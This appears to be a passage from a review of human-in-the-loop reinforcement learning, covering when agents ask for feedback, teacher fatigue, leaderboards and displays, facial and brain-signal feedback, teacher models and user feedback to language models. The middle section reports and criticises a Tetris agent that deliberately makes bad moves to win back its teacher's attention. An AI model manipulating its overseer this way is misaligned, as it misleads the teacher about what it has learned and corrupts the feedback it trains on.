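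A student may also not recognise that a situation matters. Amir and colleagues describe Pac-Man standing near both a ghost and a power pellet that would make the ghost edible. An experienced teacher knows that the next move could lose the game or earn a large reward. A student that has never eaten a ghost may value all its moves about equally. If it asks for advice only in situations it considers important, it then won't ask for advice in this one.

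A robot can avoid relying on its own confidence by watching its results instead. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule called SPARQ. The robot asks if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount, or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must also have some budget left, and enough time must have passed since its last question. Each question carries a small penalty:

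reward used for learning = task reward + weight × feedback − cost of asking

In simulation, a program taught a robot arm to pick up a cube. The budget figures are the share of the allowance each method used.

| When the robot asked | Final success | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |

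SPARQ did as well as constant asking with half as many questions, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest that the task was too simple for timing to matter. They still see an advantage in SPARQ's low, steady rate of questions, because bursts could tire a person. A test on a harder task would show whether SPARQ chooses better moments to ask than random selection does.

Tracking progress can reveal a confident error only if the coded measure detects it. If the measure counts any plate on any shelf as a success, a robot that fills the wrong shelf will seem to be doing well. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate has the same weakness because it also relies on a coded test of success. SPARQ can also ask questions unnecessarily, because a robot that has mastered its task stops improving too. SPARQ's researchers suggest ending the questions once success has stayed high for a while.

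### Allowing for a tired teacher

These rules look at what the robot needs and ignore the condition of the person answering. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* describes FALCON, a system that decides whether a classifier or a human expert should judge each image in a series. It keeps count of the cases the expert has judged, n, and assumes that the expert's accuracy first rises and then falls:

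- During the warm-up, accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²
- After the warm-up, accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

Here n₁ is the number of cases at which the expert performs best, n₂ is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, the expert's accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after five cases. It then falls to about 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60, and approaches a floor of 70%.

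If the classifier has an 85% chance of being right about an image, the expert should judge it after judging 20 cases but not after 60. Most earlier systems would make the same choice both times. FALCON also learns to plan ahead, because each case it hands to the expert leaves them more tired for the next. The designer sets lower and upper limits on the expert's share of the work.

The researchers compared methods by their accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between the expert and the classifier. FALCON did best on all four image sets. On one, its lead over the next-best method grew from 0.8 percentage points when simulated experts barely tired to 5.0 points when they tired quickly. It still led by about four points with quickly tiring experts even when it hadn't trained on that pattern of fatigue.

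All the experts were simulated, but one fatigue curve came from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again performed best with this curve. But the curve may not be typical, since experts in the much larger English screening study found cancers at the same rate throughout their sessions. Applying a fatigue curve to experts who don't tire would send cases to a less accurate classifier.

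FALCON's count would also need to change for a live teacher. It adds 1 for each case the expert judges and nothing for the rest, but a teacher can tire from watching a robot without answering anything. The count also never falls during a session, so taking a break has no effect on it. If several teachers are available, the robot could ask the least tired one. In simulations in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, choosing annotators by mood, fatigue and past accuracy led to fewer labelling errors than ignoring mood and fatigue.

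### Who should start the exchange?

Letting the robot decide when to ask spares the teacher from watching for the right moment, but it can lose information. In the crate-sorting experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, voluntary ratings were much closer than prompted ones to people's later reports of how safe they had felt.

The researchers also calculated how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each rating. Voluntary ratings seemed to reflect danger to the participant slightly better than prompted ones, although the data are consistent with no difference. The researchers suggest that a prompted person judges what has just happened, and so may not report a near miss from earlier in the session. Someone who can give a rating at any time can report it at once.

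This counts against fixed schedules more than against questions from the robot. The prompt came after every third crate, whatever the robot had been doing. A selective rule might instead have triggered it when the robot was unsure or had just passed close to someone.

A robot could ask for feedback when it is unsure and also accept it at any time, so the teacher could report errors the robot makes when it is confident. With Active AMPS, people could respond only after the robot had called them over. When the researchers asked how to improve the training, one suggestion was to let people send feedback from the desk where they were working.

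## Keeping the teacher involved

A robot that accepts feedback at any time still needs a person who is willing to give it. Some researchers have tried to hold teachers' attention by changing how the agent behaves or what people see on the screen, instead of limiting how many questions the agent asks. These methods often produce more feedback, but the extra feedback doesn't always improve the agent.

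### An agent that plays worse when feedback drops

In their second Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could win back a teacher's attention by misbehaving. They expected bad moves to bring more feedback, and more feedback to bring better play. The 79 teachers were in three groups:

- In the greedy group (19 people), the agent always made the move it predicted the teacher would rate highest.
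- In the reactive group (30 people), the agent made worse moves when its teacher's recent feedback dropped.
- In the yoked group (30 people), each agent followed the feedback record of someone in the reactive group, so its bad moves had nothing to do with its own teacher.

The agent calculated recent feedback from two running totals, A and B, which both start at zero. After each move,

A = 0.2 × old A + 1 if the teacher responded (or + 0 if not)

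B = 0.2 × old B + 1

frequency = A ÷ B

The agent then ranked its possible moves and picked at random from five of them: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down the list, the middle one and the worst. The lower the frequency, the more likely it was to pick a bad move.

This formula depends mostly on whether the teacher responded to the latest move. If a teacher has responded to every move and then misses one, the frequency drops from 100% to 20%. A second miss takes it to 4%, and a single response brings it back to 81%. If a teacher responds to every other move, the calculated frequency alternates between 83% and 17%, although the true rate is a steady 50%. The agent was therefore reacting to brief pauses, not to the slow decline that a tiring teacher might show.

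Across all the teachers, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The misbehaving agents also learned less. In later tests with the deliberate bad moves switched off, the greedy group's agents cleared significantly more lines than those of the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024).

The case for misbehaviour rests on a second analysis, which included only teachers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game. The researchers argued that a deliberate bad move doesn't stand out if the agent plays badly anyway. Among these teachers, the reactive group gave more feedback than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). In the paper's introduction, the researchers say that tying bad moves to feedback makes feedback more frequent, which is a stronger claim than the full-sample result supports.

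Selecting successful teachers also weakens the comparison. The second analysis included 16 of the 19 people in the greedy group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because dropping one member of a yoked pair meant dropping both. People who managed to train a misbehaving agent may already have been unusually diligent, so the extra feedback could reflect their diligence rather than the effect of the agent's behavior.

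Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the worse learning. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell good moves from the best. Or the bad moves may have frustrated the teachers and made their feedback less accurate. The researchers suggest retraining the agents on the same moves with a fixed rule supplying the feedback. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be the moves rather than the teachers' feedback.

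### Showing progress or uncertainty

A display can encourage feedback without making the agent play badly. In their Tetris interface study, Li and colleagues analysed data from 51 people who trained TAMER agents over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. Sixteen used the ordinary screen. Another 16 also saw a bar for each game showing how many lines the agent had cleared, and 19 saw a bar for each move showing how uncertain the agent was.

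The uncertainty bar measured how unfamiliar the board was. The program found the three most similar boards on which the teacher had already given feedback, and calculated

uncertainty = 0.55 × nearest distance + 0.30 × second distance + 0.15 × third distance

If the distances were 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty would be 3.2. Once the teacher responded, the current board would count as a board with feedback at a distance of zero, so the three distances would become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty would fall to 1.2. Praise and punishment lowered the uncertainty bar equally, whether or not the feedback was right.

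| | Ordinary screen | Lines cleared shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, compared with ordinary screen | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Moves during training, compared with ordinary screen | 1 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Feedback key presses, compared with ordinary screen | 1 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both displays increased the total amount of feedback. People who saw the lines cleared gave only about 30% as much feedback per move (key presses divided by moves) as the control group, but they gave more in total because they trained for much longer. People who saw the uncertainty bar gave about 1.4 times as much feedback per move as the control group, and their feedback declined more slowly over time.

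Li and colleagues explain the results with the maxim "you get what you measure", meaning that people work to improve whatever number they are shown. Teachers who saw the score tried to raise it, which was also the purpose of the training. Teachers who saw the uncertainty bar tried to lower it, and the easiest way was to press a key even when they had no opinion of the move.

The researchers tested this explanation by simulation, adding random praise or punishment to the control group's records. When they did this on 25% of the moves that had received no feedback, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty came close to those of the uncertainty group. Suppose a teacher gives feedback on 60 moves out of 100. Adding random feedback to a quarter of the remaining moves, which the agent would otherwise have skipped without harm, gives 70 signals, 10 of them meaningless.

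The simulation shows that careless key presses could have caused the poor results, but doesn't prove that they did. A careless-press rate of 25% fitted the first 400 moves well, while 50% fitted the later ones better. The researchers think people may have become more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

The differences in lines cleared may also be smaller than the averages suggest, since neither display had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.27 for the score and 0.24 for uncertainty). The agents made nearly all their progress in the first 600 moves, so much of the extra training came after learning had levelled off. The evidence that displays change how much people teach is much stronger than the evidence that they change what the agent learns.

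Some people may respond to an uncertain agent more strongly than others. Among questionnaire respondents who saw the uncertainty bar, those who rated themselves as more empathetic tended to train worse agents (a correlation of −0.73). But the researchers calculated 24 such correlations, from 38 questionnaires in all, so this finding needs to be replicated.

### Competition between teachers

A leaderboard gives teachers a reason to care about the score. Li, Hung and colleagues tested one with 85 people who trained Tetris agents through Facebook (*Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, 2014). One group saw only their own agent's past scores. Two other groups also saw how their agent ranked against those of their friends and other users, and one of these groups received Facebook notifications about their agent's ranking while away from the game. A control group saw no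 scores or rankings.

People who saw the leaderboard trained for longer, gave feedback on more moves and ended up with better agents. Compared with the leaderboard alone, adding the notifications raised the average training time but lowered the median, so a few people must have trained for much longer.

Reports differ on whether the notifications helped the agents. The 2014 paper found no further improvement in the agents' play. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) also reports on 85 participants, but concludes that notifications did improve learning. The difference may be partly due to the later article's additional analysis, which uses a score that teachers might have been trying to maximise.

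The museum study with Super Mario is a larger test of competition. Its leaderboard listed everyone in the group by name, rank and latest score, and because only the latest score counted, the rankings kept changing. People without a leaderboard still saw a bar for each of their agent's games, so the experiment tested what competition adds to a progress display.

Li and colleagues reported that competition significantly improved the agents' final scores (p = 0.035) and helped the best teachers most. They also reported that it could increase feedback during the first 1,000 steps. But the fuller analysis in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, based on 498 of the 561 visitors, found that this increase was not significant.

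The agents may therefore have improved because of what people taught rather than how much feedback they gave. A leaderboard could encourage people to leave lessons that earned no points, such as picking up mushrooms, and return to ones that did. That helps if the score measures what the teacher wants. A family training a household robot might not want a leaderboard that counts dishes per minute, since it could discourage them from teaching the robot to handle glasses gently.

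### Feedback that people are willing to give

Researchers can also change what they ask of the teacher. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had 20 students teach an agent the Mountain Car task. Ten judged the agent's last action as right or wrong, and ten told it to accelerate left or right next. By default, the students had half a second to respond at each step, and they could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when they tired of helping.

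Students who named the next action gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). They also responded at nearly twice the rate, but with so few people, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The researchers count it as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. They justify this threshold by the small sample, but it is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons, so they may have set it after seeing the results.

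The difference in accuracy was much clearer. Advice about the next action was about twice as accurate as verdicts on the last one, so roughly half the verdicts, or more, must have been wrong. Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay was the main cause. If a student's advice to accelerate right comes one step late, it is probably still correct, because the car usually needs to accelerate in the same direction for many steps. A late "wrong" can be applied to a different action that was correct.

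This is a reason to prefer advice in a fast task with a simple rule. The researchers had told everyone the solution beforehand, which was basically to accelerate in whatever direction the car was already moving. Few household tasks are that simple, so a teacher won't always know which action to name. The sessions covered a single attempt at the task, so they don't show which kind of feedback people would keep giving for an hour.

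The agent's mistakes also affect how much effort people put in. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two it added the right ingredient. In the other four it missed a cup, spilled onions, poured from an empty cup or added dishwasher pods.

Thirty-two people watched videos and had to respond with either a good-or-bad verdict or an instruction such as "move to left". They took longer on videos with errors, and longer still when they considered the error more serious. They tended to give instructions after errors and verdicts after successes. Another 30 people typed comments in their own words. They wrote more about errors but did not take significantly more time over them. The data from this second group were about five times as likely if errors had no effect on teaching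 time as if they had one.

The extra time in the first group may come partly from the controls, since giving an instruction meant choosing from seven options and giving a verdict meant choosing from two. Participants also could not stay silent, because each video required at least one response. Huang and colleagues show that people respond to errors in more detail, but not that errors would keep a tired teacher watching.

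### Showing whether feedback helped

Sophie's teachers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, so a robot might encourage its teacher by showing what the last lesson changed. But the lesson may have made the robot worse, and the teacher may not notice.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well people can assess updates to an agent's policy. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small board and marked the actions they would have done differently. The program then chose, from a set of ready-made policies, one that best matched their corrections. Participants did this for five rounds, and the analysis included 280 people.

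Some participants only received a message that the agent had changed, and the agent then continued with the new policy. For them, the new policy was better than the old one in 74% of cases on the board where they had given feedback, but in only 65% when averaged over 18 boards. The others saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two scores differed most.

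Replaying the same board made harmful changes hard to spot. When an update had made the agent worse across the 18 boards, people who saw the same board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. People who saw the board with the largest difference in scores were right 72.7% of the time. Yet the same-board group agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see the effect of their feedback. The display that best convinces teachers that their feedback has an effect may therefore be a poor guide to whether the feedback helped.

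Solomon and colleagues did not measure whether either display led people to give more feedback. Their method also needs a coded score to find the most revealing board, and a robot that learns only from a person has no such score. The robot could instead look for situations where its old and new policies act most differently and ask the teacher which policy to keep.

### When more feedback is worth less

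A drop in feedback isn't always a problem. Pressing a satisfied teacher for more feedback adds work and teaches the robot little, and pressing a tired one may only produce careless signals.

Deliberate mistakes can also distort the teacher's feedback, because people judge an action against what the agent usually does. Suppose the agent's moves are usually worth 0.6. If it starts making worthless moves half the time to attract attention, its average drops to 0.3. A move worth 0.6 is now 0.3 better than average, so the teacher may begin to praise a move they would otherwise have let pass. An agent that treats praise as a measure of a move's value would then overrate that move. Knox and colleagues didn't test for this effect.

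Misbehaving for attention is also a form of manipulation. The teacher sees a bad move and reasonably concludes that the agent hasn't learned, but the agent chose the move to get a reaction. Knox and colleagues suggest that the drop in quality may work as a punishment for inattention. They warn that an agent able to manipulate its teacher shouldn't always do so, because teaching takes effort, and suggest that it might seek attention only when it lacks confidence. A real robot's deliberate mistakes could also break things.

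Displays can influence people too, but a score bar gives true information that the teacher is free to ignore. The uncertainty bar also gave true information, yet it seems to have encouraged careless feedback. A designer could reduce that risk by adding a "no opinion" key that lowers the uncertainty bar without changing what the agent has learned. The teacher could then show that they were watching without making up a judgment.

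### Breaks, shorter sessions and rotating teachers

None of these experiments compared its method with giving people a rest. The evidence for breaks comes mainly from watchkeeping, where half-hour rests and even 30-second interruptions helped. The Tetris interface study let all participants, including the control group, spread their training over a week, so its results don't show whether the pauses helped.

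A break protects the agent only if the agent receives a signal that the break has started. In the museum study, teachers could press the space bar to switch off training, and Mario kept playing without learning. An agent that treats silence as approval especially needs a switch like this.

Watchkeepers' performance declines mostly in the first half-hour, so teaching sessions shorter than that are worth trying. But very short sessions could give teachers too little practice, and practice seemed to help the people who corrected the robot arm and those who supervised SPARC.

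Rotating teachers would let one rest while another works, but teachers differ in what their silence means. If a reward-focused teacher hands over to a punishment-focused one, silence changes from signalling disapproval to signalling approval. The agent should therefore keep a separate record of each teacher's style and ignore a new teacher's silences until it has enough explicit feedback to interpret them.

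A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of teaching time. One group could teach for an hour without a break, another for an hour with a score display, and a third for three 20-minute sessions with rests between them. In a fourth group, three people could teach the same agent for 20 minutes each. Researchers would then test the agents without their teachers, and check the teachers' accuracy on a few moves with known answers. Counting feedback wouldn't be enough, because teachers could give a lot of it by pressing keys at random.

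## Learning from indirect signals and from models of the teacher

An agent can also rely less on deliberate feedback. It can learn from signals that people give anyway, such as a frown or a rephrased request. Or it can learn to predict the teacher's judgements and train on those predictions after the teacher stops. Both methods save the teacher effort, but if nobody has formed a judgement about something the agent did, neither method can supply it.

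### Facial reactions

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to learn from people who didn't know they were teaching. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

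Software extracted facial and head movements from the videos, and a neural network learned to predict which of the three events a reaction went with. The network had no information about the taxi or the map, so it could also be applied to other tasks.

Reading faces is hard, partly because a smile can mean frustration as well as pleasure. Six of the researchers watched the reactions with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three events, but only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on new recordings of the same people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its estimate of which objects were good as it drove. It did better than random driving with nine of them, and with seven its final estimate favoured a ranking that leads to the best driving. Random driving is a weak baseline, and each live session was a single short game.

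### Brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic signal called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this signal through electrodes on the scalp, so a person could in principle judge a robot without moving.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used public brain recordings of 12 people watching a real robot make errors. For each person, they trained a decoder on the other 11 people's recordings. It was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. They then used the decoded signals to help train a simulated arm to carry a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% for an arm that had only a reward for finishing and penalties for collisions, and 54% for one that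 had a detailed hand-written reward. The researchers call the brain signals comparable to the hand-written reward, which is generous given that gap, though results varied widely between runs.

A second study from the same university, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), used the same recordings and a similar task. Its reward at each step was

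total reward = coded reward + weight × (0.5 − p)

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error. The two studies disagree about how large the weight should be.

| | July 2025 study | November 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the brain signal | 1 − p | 0.5 − p |
| Training steps | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Weights tried | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
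| Best weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Success with the coded reward alone | 0% (late in training) | 22% |

In the November study, success fell from 37% at a weight of 0.3 to 26% at 0.4 and 14% at 0.5. The researchers blame the drop on noise in the signal, which a heavy weight amplifies. But a weight of 0.4 did better than 0.1 in the July study, the reverse of the November result.

The different formulas don't readily explain this. Using 1 − p instead of 0.5 − p adds the same bonus to every step. If all attempts last equally long, the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. If success ends an attempt early, the bonus rewards the robot for taking longer, which should make a heavy weight work worse in the July study, not better. A likelier reason is that in July the coded reward alone taught the arm almost nothing, so even a noisy signal was worth weighting heavily. In November the arm could learn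 something without the signal, and the noise could disrupt that learning. Designers shouldn't copy either number.

A decoder's accuracy can also overstate how reliable a single signal is. Suppose a decoder is right 80% of the time, whether or not the robot has made an error. If half of 1,000 actions are wrong, it flags 400 errors and 100 correct actions. Once only 5% are wrong, it flags 40 errors and 190 correct actions, so most flags are false alarms. The robot can still learn by averaging over many repetitions, because the decoder flags 80% of wrong actions and only 20% of correct ones.

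### When the person looks away

Both brain-signal studies replayed old recordings instead of having someone watch the simulated arm. The results show that a robot can learn from signals of roughly that quality, but not that a person would keep producing them for an hour. Kim's master's thesis (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the July experiment again, so it adds no independent evidence.

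With EEG, the teacher doesn't have to press a key but still has to watch, because an error-related potential depends on the person noticing the error. Someone at the sink who doesn't see a plate go on the wrong shelf will not react to it, and a decoder that outputs a low p for that step will reward the mistake.

A robot can also misread a face because the person may be reacting to something else. If the person at the sink drops a glass and winces, the robot could take the wince as feedback about the plate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their participants focused on the agent, while people in real settings are often busy with their own tasks. They suggest that a future system should also infer whether a reaction concerns the agent. Even a person who is watching may show no expression, which is as ambiguous as silence.

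### A model that takes over from the teacher

If the teacher can't keep watching, a model of the teacher can continue in their place. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people guided agents in a bowling game, a treasure hunt in a maze and a game of hide-and-seek. They moved the mouse over a scale from bad to good instead of pressing keys, and the agent added this score to the game's own reward at every step.

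During the ten minutes of teaching, a neural network learned to predict the scores from what the agent saw and did. It then supplied scores for another ten minutes without the teacher. On the maze games, agents reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents using the same learning method without a teacher.

This doesn't show how much the substitute contributed, because the game's reward continued after the teacher left and the comparison didn't include an agent that had a teacher for ten minutes and then only the game's reward.

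The mouse could also harm learning because, unlike a key, it gives feedback even when the teacher does nothing. If a tired teacher leaves it near "good" and looks away, every step gets a high score, and the substitute learns from those scores too.

### Correcting for a changing standard

*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the feedback from those 50 people and finds that the same teacher often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. The paper suggests that teachers praise exploration early and later expect the agent to head for the goal.

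If a teacher's standard changes, a model that stands in for the teacher can score the wrong behaviour higher. Suppose a teacher at first gives 0.4 for exploring and 0 for standing still, and later lowers both scores by 0.6. At any given time, exploring scores 0.4 more than standing still. But if 90% of the standing still happens early and 90% of the exploring happens late, standing still averages −0.06 and exploring averages −0.14. A model that predicts average scores would therefore rate an agent that stands still above one that explores.

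The program compares only scores given close together. Ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, produce 45 pairs, and differences smaller than 5% of the scale count as ties. The reward model learns which behaviour in each pair the teacher scored higher, so a slow change in the teacher's standard largely cancels out.

These models then trained agents without a teacher for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. With the 15 teachers who scored best on cognitive tests, agents did better than with GUIDE's substitute in all three games. With all 50 teachers, they did slightly worse in the treasure hunt. Comparing nearby scores corrects for drift in a teacher's standard but not for careless scoring.

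A second version had all 50 teachers' models vote on each pair. It gave the best results overall, and in the maze games it beat an expert-designed reward. For one maze game, though, the votes required more than eight hours of teaching in total, which few households could supply.

In all of these tests, the agents stayed close to what the teachers had judged. The agents trained on the same games, and the games' own rewards could still correct them. A household robot in a situation its teacher never judged would have only the teacher model's prediction, which could be as wrong as the stale reward models described earlier.

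### Labels from other AI systems

A general AI model could judge such new situations because it has learned about much more than one teacher's session. It also doesn't get tired. The most recent evidence on such models' judgements comes from text.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether AI judges recognise improvements that depend on human feedback. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by deleting the condition that stops a database command from erasing every user. A model then tried to improve each answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

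| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked a stronger AI judge which answer was better in the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem. With inserted errors, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one. In real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The rest include ties as well as wrong choices.

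The figures for real conversations are less certain. An AI system also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed well with people's for inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (0.24).

The larger model's performance as a judge is a more useful guide to when a person is needed. It chose the smaller model's corrected answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback itself. AI labels may therefore be weakest where human feedback helps most. A designer could use these labels for routine judgements and save the teacher's attention for problems the AI can't solve alone.

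### What users say next

People often react to a language model's answer in their next message. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used these reactions to train a model in a game. A person described several of ten abstract shapes, and the model had up to 20 turns to select them. A reply such as "No, the other one" shows that the model was wrong, even if the model can't work out which shape the person meant.

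After each round of games, the original version of the model reread the conversations and labelled each action positive or negative based on what the person said next. The researchers then retrained the playing model on the actions with positive labels. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model succeeded in 33% of games when tested again at the end, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to give better descriptions. The experiment used 7,230 games across several versions of the method. Training on the negative labels as well gave worse results.

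More than 90% of the actions labelled positive drew a positive or neutral reaction. But the labelling instructions counted moving on to the next stage as a positive sign, so the method relies partly on treating silence as approval. The last action in each game got no label because nothing followed it. This missing label matters more outside the laboratory, where people often leave after one answer, whether it satisfied them or made them give up.

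Feedback in ordinary conversations is harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled about 100 real conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages, nearly all of it negative. An automatic labeller found only 36% of the feedback. Users sometimes praised the model for answering harmful requests it should have refused, so training on praise could make a model less safe. Using the content of users' complaints improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

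Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such feedback seems less useful than it is because AI judges fail to detect the improvements. The 2025 study provides some support for this. Its automatic scorer rated an answer that used the user's complaint above a fresh answer 48% of the time when the scorer was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't.

### Who responds

Few users rate answers deliberately. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The tone of their next messages gave a signal on about 8% of turns, 7% negative and 1% positive. A third of conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message to analyse.

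Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain that ratings are usually "missing not at random", which means that whether someone responds depends on how good the answer was. A small sample of such ratings is hard to use because it isn't representative. They cite a system whose ratings were 34% positive although its estimated quality was 83%. That estimate comes from an earlier description of their own correction method, so it isn't an independent check.

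A gap of that size doesn't require extreme behaviour. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 answers are good, and 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied ones give a rating. The system gets 83 positive ratings and about 161 negative ones, so 34% are positive. It would get about the same counts if only 3,400 answers were good and every user had a 2.4% chance of responding, so it's impossible to distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone.

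In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, the plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction that used rough outside knowledge of response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. Similar corrections without that knowledge were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 73% to 76% of ratings of Anthropic's Claude were positive in two months of late 2024. It also notes that raters are self-selected, so the figure doesn't show how satisfied users who didn't leave ratings were.

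The same bias can enter training. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of users who copy factual answers they like but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. A model trained to use copying as a sign of approval could learn to give factual explanations when users only want to chat. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction. Across ten updates to a live system, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions, but the paper warns that using the score alone would mostly favour a positive tone.

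A single teacher can create this bias during a long session. If a tired teacher reports only blatant errors, the feedback overrepresents dropped plates and leaves out misplaced ones. The robot would then learn mostly from the moments when the teacher was most alert or most annoyed, much as Cobot learned mostly from a few active users.

### Copies of tired judgements

A substitute trained on early or tired judgements reproduces them and can repeat them many times. At the rate used in *Pref-GUIDE*, ten minutes of teaching yields about 1,200 scores. Over the next 50 minutes, a substitute scoring at the same rate would produce another 6,000 without adding any information about what the teacher wants. Training on paid raters' preferences would spread rater-state bias in the same way. Learning from follow-up messages has an advantage because each round of conversations brings new human reactions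 to the model's current behaviour.

The usual test of a model that stands in for the teacher wouldn't detect whether it had learned the effects of the teacher's fatigue. Zhang and colleagues set aside one in five stretches of play to check that their model could predict scores it hadn't trained on. If the teacher had been tired, fatigue would have affected those scores too, and a model that reproduced its effects would pass. A better test would be to have the teacher judge some of the agent's latest behaviour after a rest, then compare those judgements with the model's.
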